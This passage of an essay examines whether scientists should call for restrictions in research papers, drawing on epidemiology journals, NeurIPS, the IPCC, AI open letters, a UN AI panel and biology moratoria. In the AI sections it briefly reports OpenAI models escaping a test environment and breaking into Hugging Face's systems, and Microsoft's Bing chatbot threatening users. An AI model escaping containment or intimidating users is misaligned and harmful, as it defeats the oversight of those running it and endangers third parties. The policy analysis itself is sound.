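On personal attacks, Weed and Mink replied that a comfortable professional life is not the main measure of a scientist's responsibilities. They concluded that the benefits of public stewardship outweigh the risks, citing the American College of Epidemiology's ethics guidelines.

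Even if all their replies are right, they do not settle what belongs in a research paper. An epidemiologist could testify to a parliament, sit on an advisory committee and write a commentary, and still follow the rule at *Epidemiology*.

### How often authors recommend, and on what grounds

Jackson, Lee and Samet (1999), in *Frequency of policy recommendations in epidemiologic publications*, took a random sample of articles from three journals. The first author read them all under a standard protocol, and the second checked every article with a policy statement and a tenth of the rest. They found policy statements in 23.8% of the articles overall, with 30% in *Annals of Epidemiology*, 26.7% in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* and 8.3% in *Epidemiology*. Just over half of the statements concerned public health practice, and about a quarter clinical practice.

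Bann and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, using a language model to classify 45,807 abstracts published in ten journals between 1990 and 2024. The share with a policy claim rose from 17.6% in the 1990s to 35.8% in 2020–2024. Human readers who classified a separate sample of 400 abstracts, without seeing the dates or the model's answers, found a steeper rise.

The study's definition of a policy claim included vague remarks such as "This has implications for policy", so the figures are too high as a count of recommendations. But the researchers read only abstracts, so they missed any advice that appeared later in a paper.

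Over the whole period, 3.7% of abstracts in *Epidemiology* contained a claim, compared with 62.5% in *The Lancet Public Health*, which encourages policy relevance. The *American Journal of Epidemiology*, at 9.9%, is a fairer comparison because it publishes more similar work. In both studies, the rate in *Epidemiology* was roughly a third of that in its closest peer, which is consistent with the rule reducing recommendations without eliminating them. The rule may also have moved some recommendations to other journals instead of preventing them, if authors with a strong policy message submitted their papers elsewhere.

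Claims also became more common in the *Journal of Epidemiology and Community Health*, which had introduced the policy box, rising from 20.8% of abstracts in the 1990s to 41.1% in 2020–2024. The box probably does not explain most of this, because the *American Journal of Public Health* had a similar rise, from 24.5% to 46.2%. Bann and colleagues point to growing pressure on researchers to demonstrate "impact", which has affected university funding in Britain and Australia. They cite a survey in which 80% of researchers working on cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, reported pressure to overstate their findings to demonstrate impact.

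Supporters of recommendations have more reason to worry about where the claims appeared. They were most common in qualitative studies, such as those based on interviews (46.7%), and in cross-sectional studies (36.9%), which examine people at a single point in time and so can rarely separate cause from effect. Experiments, which are much better at establishing causes, were among the studies with the fewest claims. However, Bann and colleagues could identify the design of only a third of the papers, and they did not assess whether individual claims were justified. The advice in a small interview study, for example, may be based on decades of other research.

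*Occurrence and nature of questionable research practices in the reporting of messages* (Gerrits, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) assessed whether papers justified their recommendations. It covered 116 health services papers published in 2016 by researchers at 13 Dutch institutions. Two reviewers read each paper independently and then agreed on a verdict. They found that 34.5% of the papers made no recommendations and 31.0% made recommendations without adequate justification, which is nearly half (about 36 of 76) of the papers that made any. The reviewers applied a low standard, counting a recommendation as inadequately justified if the paper gave no explanation for it.

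The study only partly supports a ban on recommendations, because its reviewers also counted making no recommendation as a questionable practice. Authors would not necessarily do much better by stating only implications. Half of the papers stated implications for policy or practice, and about 22 of those 58 (38%) did not justify them adequately.

Climate research has similar problems. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change avoids prescribing policy in its reports, but researchers can do so in their own papers. In 2026 the University of Cambridge's *Policy recommendations in climate-related research often ‘an afterthought’* described a review, led by Evangelos Danopoulos, of over 3,000 papers on reducing climate change. Recommendations were often missing, took no account of uncertainty, or amounted to "wish lists" with little connection to the findings. Danopoulos said many of the wish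 lists seemed to reflect whatever was topical at the time. His team proposed a tool to help researchers write better recommendations rather than a rule against them.

These studies show that many authors give advice without doing the work it requires. They do not show that bad advice in papers has led governments to adopt bad policies, and reviewers could fix much of the problem by insisting on a justification, without banning recommendations. But the studies do count against making recommendations compulsory. Bann, Courtin and colleagues (2024), in *Dialling back 'impact' claims*, object to compelling researchers to draw policy conclusions from single studies. A norm that researchers should say in every AI paper whether to restrict the technology would have to avoid the same fault.

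### When the author is also the inventor

In AI, as in the Device X example, a recommendation needs more than test results. The Parkinson's team can work out how many healthy applicants an insurer would wrongly flag, but not what the insurer would do next. If it refuses everyone the model flags, those healthy people are denied cover. If it pays for each of them to see a neurologist, most may lose only an afternoon. The case for a ban depends heavily on how insurers would respond, and the recordings contain no information about that.

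Basing policy on a single study is also risky in AI, especially when authors make demands about a whole class of systems. If one applicant in 100 is ill, as before, half of the flags from a rival model with 99% accuracy would still be false alarms, but at 99.9% accuracy the share would fall to about 9%. A permanent ban on all such models because of their false alarms could therefore stay in force after better models had removed the reason for it. The privacy objection would remain, and might even be stronger for a more accurate model, but the team's accuracy tests are not evidence about privacy.

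The objection is weaker when the call concerns only the model in the paper. Other researchers could run more trials of Device X, and a committee could review them all before advising the ministry. But the inventors' paper may be the only evidence about a newly built AI system. If the inventors keep the model private, nobody else can add to that evidence, so the wider literature a committee would wait for may never exist.

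A call to restrict something can also require less information than a call to adopt it. If Device X had doubled the risk of death and had no benefit, researchers could have advised against it without knowing its price or how often people crash. The Parkinson's model might help neurologists, so the team would need to weigh that benefit before asking for a ban on all uses. Asking that nobody use the model on people without symptoms would require less additional evidence, although the team would still need to consider whether early detection would help those people.

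The argument for leaving policy to others assumes that others will take it up. This is often reasonable in medicine, where a new drug normally cannot go on sale until a regulator has examined the evidence, whether or not the researchers who tested it make policy recommendations. But an AI team can often put its model online the day it publishes the paper, without anyone's approval. Doctors who wanted to use the Parkinson's model for diagnosis would probably have to comply with rules on medical devices, but those rules might not apply to an insurer using it to screen phone calls.

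Medicine once had a similar gap in regulation. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device inserted into the womb, went on sale in the United States in 1971, marketed as a better alternative to the pill. By 1974 American women had received about 2.2 million, although no federal agency had assessed the device before it was sold. The Food and Drug Administration began regulating medical devices only in 1976, after complications with the Shield prompted a new law. If researchers had studied such a device in 1972 and left policy decisions to a regulator, the manufacturer would have made those decisions.

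Authors who invented a system control at least its first release. They need no policy expertise to write "We will not license this model to insurers", because the sentence describes their own conduct. They need much more expertise to tell a legislature to forbid every insurer from using any such model.

Inventors also have interests. If the car company's engineers had called for a law requiring Device X, readers would have suspected them of trying to sell more devices. An inventor who asks people not to use an invention is more believable, because the inventor appears to be giving up money. But a company can also advertise its product's power by calling it dangerous, or gain from a restriction that keeps smaller rivals out. A declaration of financial interests would help readers judge calls to require an invention and calls to restrict one.

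*Epidemiology* lets researchers make recommendations in a separate commentary, but in AI a commentary would take longer to appear. Because of arXiv's rule on position papers, the model could be in use for months before the argument for restricting it appeared there. The team could avoid the delay by stating in the research paper how many healthy people an insurer would wrongly flag, which *Epidemiology*'s rule against recommendations would allow. A legislator or a consumer group could use that figure to argue for a restriction. But Phillips and colleagues worried that in epidemiology, hardly anyone else would make such arguments if the researchers did not, and AI may have even fewer people whose job it is.

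## The case for leaving the call to collective bodies

A conference or an expert panel could do the policy work that individual authors lack the time or training for. On this view, a single paper is weak grounds for a restriction. Authors should publish their findings, and a call for restrictions should come only after experts have compared the evidence and agreed on what it shows.

Some invented numbers illustrate the weakness of relying on a single study. Suppose researchers suspect 1,000 AI systems of a dangerous flaw, and 100 really have it. A study detects the flaw in 80% of the systems that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. One study of each system would produce 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 64% of the alarms would be right. If independent teams then repeated the study on the 125 flagged systems, they would confirm about 64 correct alarms and two false ones,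 so about 97% of the confirmed alarms would be right.

The new tests make the alarm more reliable. If a hundred experts read only the first study and endorsed it, their endorsement would not make the alarm more reliable unless they had checked the study for mistakes.

### A role for NeurIPS

In the position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus. Consensus here means general agreement among experts as rigorous evidence accumulates. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and NeurIPS received over 25,000 submissions in 2025. An international report by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, synthesises it. But when Bommasani wrote the paper, before the United Nations set up its own panel, there was no established process for forming a consensus on AI policy.

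Such a process has to be legitimate, meaning that the participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join, and it has to be credible to outsiders. Bommasani thinks NeurIPS is the best candidate on both counts, because more than 16,000 people attended in 2024 and Google Scholar ranks it seventh among all scientific venues by a citation measure. Government summits on AI are too political. The American vice president promised at the 2023 summit to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", but a new vice president said at the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about safety.

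NeurIPS also has a credibility problem, because it depends on the AI industry for much of its funding. Bommasani believes the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, whereas much of the field would have a conflict over a question such as whether to restrict the largest models.

Bommasani proposes three inexpensive pilots. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A one-year special track would take papers that help build consensus, such as surveys of scientists' views or analyses of why studies conflict. The conference would also hold a debate on an unsettled question and survey researchers before and after it. In 2022, researchers in natural language processing ran a comparable survey on controversial issues.

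The paper suggests starting with the questions of which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how a law should define the models it covers. An American executive order, for example, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good proxy for risk.

Bommasani avoids broader questions such as whether regulating AI is currently a good idea, so these pilots would probably not produce a call for restriction. They could still help authors who want to make one. If experts had agreed that screening models must pass a test on a group in which few people are ill, the Parkinson's team could report that its model had failed that test, which would be more persuasive than the team's own opinion.

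Some researchers will object that a scientific conference should not involve itself in policy. Bommasani replies that consensus already forms at NeurIPS through peer review, that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy, and that its scope has always grown. One of its 2024 award winners, a paper on collecting human feedback from many cultures, would have been out of place in 1987. These replies justify research on policy at NeurIPS, but they do not show that the conference may speak for everyone who attends, since many came to present work on other subjects.

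Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before they reached a consensus. People who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. For instance, many experts accept that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much danger it adds beyond that of existing technology, although they dispute the amount. But a call for restriction needs some agreement on the size of the danger, so agreement on how to measure it, which is the easiest to reach, may not be enough to support one.

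### How the IPCC agrees on a text

Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations established in 1988 and which has produced six major assessments. As Bommasani describes it, the process works as follows:

1. Governments and organisations nominate experts. A bureau selects the authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders and disciplines.
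2. The authors divide into three working groups, on the physical science, on the effects of climate change and adaptation to them, and on ways to limit it.
3. Each group meets repeatedly and seeks agreement through discussion, without voting. If the authors cannot agree, they express the uncertainty in standard terms that correspond to ranges of probability. They can also describe rival interpretations and attach dissenting comments.
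4. Outside reviewers comment on the drafts over several rounds.
5. Governments edit the Summary for Policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the scientific consensus.

The last step gives governments a stake in the result. Once they have endorsed the summary, they are not supposed to reopen its content in the UN climate negotiations.

The IPCC calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". It can report how much warming a given cut in emissions would avoid, but it does not tell governments to make the cut. A similar body for AI could estimate what a two-year moratorium on some technology would prevent and what losses it would cause, but someone else would have to call for the moratorium. Other collective bodies have made such calls themselves, as biologists did in a 1974 letter on recombinant DNA and a committee of the Association for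 Computing Machinery did on face recognition.

Critics of the IPCC say that seeking consensus leads it to play down extreme outcomes. Its authors agree most easily on expected outcomes with numerical estimates, so they may give little attention to less certain and more severe possibilities, or leave them out.

The omission can matter more than everything the authors agree on. Suppose a panel agrees that a technology will cause 2 units of ordinary harm a year. Its members also think the technology could cause a disaster costing 1,000 units, but their estimates of the yearly probability run from 0.1% to 10%. The expected harm from the disaster is then between

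0.001 × 1,000 = 1 and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units a year.

A report that gave only the agreed figure would leave out an amount between half and fifty times the size of that figure. The panel could instead publish the whole range, if its members accepted it as fair. Bommasani acknowledges that experts on AI disagree most about extreme risks, so a consensus process for AI would face this problem with extreme risks, where omissions matter most.

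### The cost of waiting for evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can delay needed regulation. Experts can only agree on the evidence they have, and companies control much of it. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good record can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986.

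The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. If a technology can't be restricted until experts agree, companies that profit from it have a reason to keep them divided.

However, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. A law against insurers using the Parkinson's model would be substantive, while one requiring the developer to register the model and report harmful incidents would regulate the process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports would supply the missing evidence.

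Casper and colleagues also criticise an earlier article by Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, which held that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They find its milestones too vague for anyone to know when researchers have met them, and object that five of its authors did not disclose ties to industry. Still, the two positions overlap on bans, which are among the most committal policies. Under Casper and colleagues' argument, a team with one worrying result has better grounds to ask for mandatory reporting than for a permanent ban.

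### Three open letters

Many scientists have called for restrictions without waiting for a formal process. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, more than 1,000 experts and public figures signed it. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award in computer science, but also Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry.

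The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. That makes it a moratorium, and also a research pause, because it covers development as well as release. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

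The statement also reverses the usual role of consensus. If regulators must wait for experts to agree that a technology is dangerous, disagreement leaves it unrestricted, whereas under the statement disagreement would keep the prohibition in force. The wording leaves open who would decide when the two conditions had been met.

Development continued. The institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause had not slowed the industry either, according to The Decoder. By July 2026, employees of leading AI companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that those companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

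In their letter, these employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to stop. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, according to the Future of Life Institute.

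Two months later Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House, promising voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. In *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, Landymore (2026) attributes the accord to a series of security incidents and wider alarm about AI, so it is unclear whether the letter made much difference. In the best-known incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

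Those incidents also prompted the letter of 13 October 2026, signed by about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually become public. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they considered voluntary commitments inadequate. In the short term, they wanted developers to use strong containment, including disconnecting such models from the internet, according to *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

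Most of this is process regulation in Casper and colleagues' sense, and their own proposals include incident reporting. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) notes that Canada's AI minister had already suggested an international board with similar functions in September. Four days before the letter appeared, the European Union's technology chief said that the EU's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Neither was responding to the letter, which is too recent for its effect to be judged fairly.

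### What a list of signatures shows

A list of signatures gives a minimum count of the people who were willing to support a text in public. People who share a worry can also learn from it that they are not alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, saying that it helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

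But a list does not show what share of a field agrees. Suppose all 400 signatories of the October 2026 letter had been among the 16,000 people at NeurIPS in 2024. Their signatures would prove that at least 2.5% of that group supported the letter, but the true share could be 5% or 90%. If researchers instead surveyed 400 attendees chosen at random, and everyone answered, the margin of error would be at most about

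1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) = 0.049,

or five percentage points. The survey that Bommasani proposes could therefore reveal more about agreement than a much longer list of names.

Signatories may also want different things. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the July letter as a request to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". But Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed, wrote alongside the letter that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". All the signatories could support the request for tools, whether they hoped to use them immediately or hoped never to use them.

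Organisers can attract more signatures by asking for less. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so people can sign it even if they disagree with one another about every possible restriction.

A missing signature is just as hard to interpret. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October 2026 letter. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. This view does not by itself conflict with the letter's request for containment standards, which are a remedy for engineering failures.

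Signatures are not independent evidence, either. The 400 scientists were mostly reacting to the same few incidents, so their number is weak evidence of how likely another incident is. Employees may sign more readily when their chief executive already has, as Granovetter's model would predict. If so, their signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than a statement that puts a career at risk.

### The United Nations panel

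The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025, is the closest thing AI has to the IPCC. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel, whose 40 experts come from all regions. So far it has published assessments of the evidence. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on governing AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time evidence of a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. This warning is close to Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from a body whose purpose is to supply evidence.

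The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has also worked faster than the IPCC, which takes years to complete each major assessment. In September it released a brief on the Hugging Face incident, about two months after OpenAI disclosed it. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what happened from what more capable systems might do later. It does not predict a severe loss of human control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. This is one way to discuss an extreme outcome without first agreeing on its probability.

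Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose their authority if they neglect either political legitimacy or scientific credibility. Bengio's two roles make it harder to maintain both. Three weeks after the panel published its brief, he signed the letter calling for an international body. He made that demand outside the panel, but a government that dislikes it could still use it to question the panel's neutrality.

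Forty experts could not examine every new system. They might assess voice-based health screening in general, but they are unlikely to review one team's Parkinson's model before an insurer can download it.

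## What calls for restraint achieved in biology

Biologists have called for restrictions on their own technologies several times since 1974, and most of those calls are old enough to have had results. They asked for research on recombinant DNA, bird flu and mirror life to stop, but were mostly concerned with the use of gene drives and heritable genome editing. The Parkinson's team also wants to limit use, but does not object to other researchers studying its model.

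### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s, biologists could join pieces of DNA from different organisms. They copied this recombinant DNA by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with disease-causing bacteria. An inserted gene might therefore spread among people, animals or plants, with unpredictable effects.

Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. Paul Berg of Stanford University chaired the committee that responded, and its eleven members published their recommendations as a letter in *Science*. At least four of them had done experiments of this kind, which the letter cites. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

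- making new plasmids (pieces of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself.

The committee asked only that scientists not "lightly" undertake experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. The research pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The committee asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee to test the hazards and write guidelines. The committee also called for an international meeting early the next year. It acknowledged in the letter that its concern rested on "potential rather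 than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in California and proposed a framework for assessing the risks and containing the experiments. In June 1976, NIH issued guidelines for the researchers it funded, based largely on that framework, according to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* in Issues in Science and Technology.

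On the evening NIH announced the guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a public hearing on whether to allow the research in the city. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, knowing the city might ban the work if the board could not agree on rules. In February 1977 the city council passed an ordinance that went further than the NIH guidelines, with a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Several other university towns wrote their own rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so the stricter rules evidently did not drive the research away.

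### Bird flu

In 2011 two teams made versions of H5N1, a dangerous bird flu virus, that spread easily between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Before either team published its paper, the US government asked the journals to delete key details.

In a letter to *Science* and *Nature* on 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause. According to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP, they would not do research leading to H5N1 viruses "more transmissible in mammals" or experiment with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. The letter did not mention publication, and both papers appeared in full while the pause was still in force.

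The signatories' promise was easy to believe because they were stopping their own work, but the pause also served their interests. Fouchier acknowledged that they were concerned the government might step in and halt the research. The US institute that had funded both studies praised the pause, and American agencies said they would abide by it.

The 60-day pause on H5N1 transmission research lasted a year, during which governments reached different conclusions about safety. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, noted that Dutch advisers still considered an enhanced version of the second-highest containment level adequate, while Canada's public health agency required the highest level.

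In January 2013, forty of the scientists declared the pause over. According to MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium*, they told researchers in their letter not to restart in countries that had yet to decide on conditions, including the United States. Fouchier planned to resume his non-NIH-funded work within weeks, but Kawaoka had to wait for the American rules.

The conditions for ending the pause were easy to meet, and the researchers themselves set them and decided that they had met them. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) says the pause was meant to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures and give governments time to review their policies. None of these required anyone to show that the benefits outweighed the risks. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end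 the pause "premature and irresponsible" because nobody had independently assessed whether they did, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). A *Nature* editorial agreed that such an assessment was still missing.

### Gene drives

A parent with one copy of a gene normally passes it to half of its offspring, but a gene drive passes to more than half. The drive encodes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell copies the drive into the gap when it repairs the cut. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* (Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues, 2014) proposed building drives with Cas9, a gene-editing enzyme that scientists can direct to almost any DNA sequence. Such a drive might make wild mosquitoes unable to transmit malaria, or wipe out an invasive species.

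Some arithmetic shows how fast a drive could spread. Let q be the share of gene copies in a population that contain the drive, and let e be the share of cases in which the copying works. An animal with one copy passes the drive to (1 + e)/2 of its offspring. If animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is

q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + e)/2 = q + e × q(1 − q).

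For an ordinary gene, e is 0 and the share does not change. If e is 0.9 and the drive starts at 1%, its share passes 50% in the seventh generation and 99% in the tenth. A real drive would usually spread more slowly, because it may weaken the animals that carry it, and some would evolve resistance. But a few insects that escaped from a laboratory could have the same effect as a deliberate release, so a restriction on use also has to cover some research.

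Esvelt and three co-authors had not built such a drive. They published the idea first so that people could discuss it before anyone made it work, and consulted environmental organisations beforehand. The paper that described the method also contained their conditions:

- Research on drives that could spread in the wild should take place only after a careful and fully transparent review.
- Other research could continue with containment. Scientists could study tropical mosquitoes in a climate too cold for them, for example, or have the drive cut a sequence that wild animals lack.
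- Any laboratory that built a drive to spread a trait should also build a second drive to reverse it.
- Each proposed use needed its own assessment, after public discussion.

The paper warned that a reversal drive might restore the genes without repairing the ecological damage. A companion article for policymakers in *Science* pointed out that American rules would treat a gene drive as a veterinary medicine or a toxin, and that security rules covered only listed pathogens.

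A year later, 27 scientists published an article on safeguards and the National Academy of Sciences set up a task force, according to BioCentury's *Drive safely* (2015). The National Academies' report found considerable gaps in knowledge and recommended deciding on each application individually. Esvelt and his 2014 co-author George Church later joined Long, Alphey and colleagues in *Core commitments for field trials of gene drive organisms* (2020). The 2014 call therefore led to several rounds of professional guidance, although it is less clear how much they changed what laboratories did.

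The gene drive paper by Esvelt and colleagues is the closest biological precedent for what the Parkinson's team wants to do, because it contained both the request for restraint and the method. But Esvelt and colleagues wrote it before they had a working drive, whereas the Parkinson's team would be publishing a model that anyone with the files could run.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on to later generations. In March 2015 two groups called for restraint within days of each other. One, writing in *Nature*, included developers of gene editing for patients and asked scientists to stop editing human embryos even for research. The other, writing in *Science*, included Berg and Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing. It wanted to discourage attempts to produce children from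 edited embryos but let laboratory research continue. In December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead with such births until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos his team had edited. Scientists widely condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

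The next call came in a 2019 *Nature* article, in which Berg and 17 others, including the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, asked governments to commit to a moratorium on clinical use and suggested that it last five years. Under their proposal, a country could then allow a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and had broad support at home. Research that did not lead to a pregnancy could continue throughout. No global moratorium followed, and in 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year one.

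### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite of both. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. But it could still grow on nutrients that have no handedness.

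In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They published a 299-page technical report with the article, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Most of the group had been sceptical of the danger at first, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day. One of these was Kate Adamala, who had already worked towards mirror cells, as Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reported.

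Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, since either would be a big step toward a mirror cell. They recommended no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which could lead to longer-lasting drugs, and thought most work on synthetic cells should continue.

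The prohibition would end only if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on people who want to proceed, as the 2025 statement on superintelligence does. Adamala and colleagues could justify that burden by weighing risks against benefits. They judged that whole mirror bacteria would offer little benefit, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways, while no countermeasure could protect entire ecosystems.

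The authors helped to found a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", work that makes a biological agent more harmful. The definition explicitly includes creating "mirror organisms", according to Clemson University (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the prohibition does not yet cover private laboratories, but that an interagency group will consider how to include them.

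In the same month, Ireland (2026) found in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that experts broadly agreed nobody should create mirror life, but that preventing it was proving difficult. Researchers still disagree about whether to ban it now, and as of September no government had passed a law against the research, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years.

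### What biology had that AI lacks

Small fields can coordinate more easily. In 1974 only "several groups" were planning the experiments that worried Berg's committee, and in 2013 flu researchers said that few countries hosted transmission studies. In fields that small, most people can see whether their colleagues are keeping a promise. AI research is far too large for that. However, only a handful of companies can train the largest models, so a pause limited to those models would involve few parties, though they are commercial rivals.

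Control over funding also helped. NIH paid for much of the recombinant DNA research and for both bird flu studies, so it could make a request a condition of its grants. In 2013 Kawaoka therefore had to keep waiting, while Fouchier could restart the work that had other funding. Leading AI companies fund their research with money from customers and investors, and no single funder could impose a rule on all of them. The 2026 American policy bars federal money for mirror organisms, but for AI used in biology it only sets up a group to monitor developments, as Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported.

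By 2012, governments could also consult established biosafety agencies, and laboratories already had standard containment levels. AI laboratories rarely need anyone's approval, and they have no agreed containment levels that a regulator could require. But biologists also lacked some of this in 1974, and Berg's committee asked for an advisory committee and guidelines because they did not exist. Their absence in AI could likewise be a reason to ask for them.

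Biologists also work with physical materials. Adamala and colleagues suggested monitoring purchases of mirror-image DNA components, which anyone building a mirror genome would need. The closest equivalent in AI is the large number of specialised chips needed to train the biggest models. A model like the one for Parkinson's would need far fewer chips, and once its files were public, people could copy them at almost no cost.

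Timing may have mattered as much as any of this. Berg's committee wrote before companies had formed around recombinant DNA, and Adamala and colleagues wrote at least a decade before anyone could make a mirror bacterium. That early, few people have jobs or investments to lose from a restriction. Most calls for restriction in AI papers would concern systems that already work and resemble products the industry already sells.

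Biologists who got others to stop had usually specified which experiments they meant, as Berg's committee did when it asked scientists to defer two types. A call to pause "dangerous AI" is so general that two laboratories could both claim to be complying while doing very different things. The Parkinson's team could be as precise as Berg's committee, because "Insurers should not run this model on applicants" identifies the model, the user and the use.

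### What the critics say

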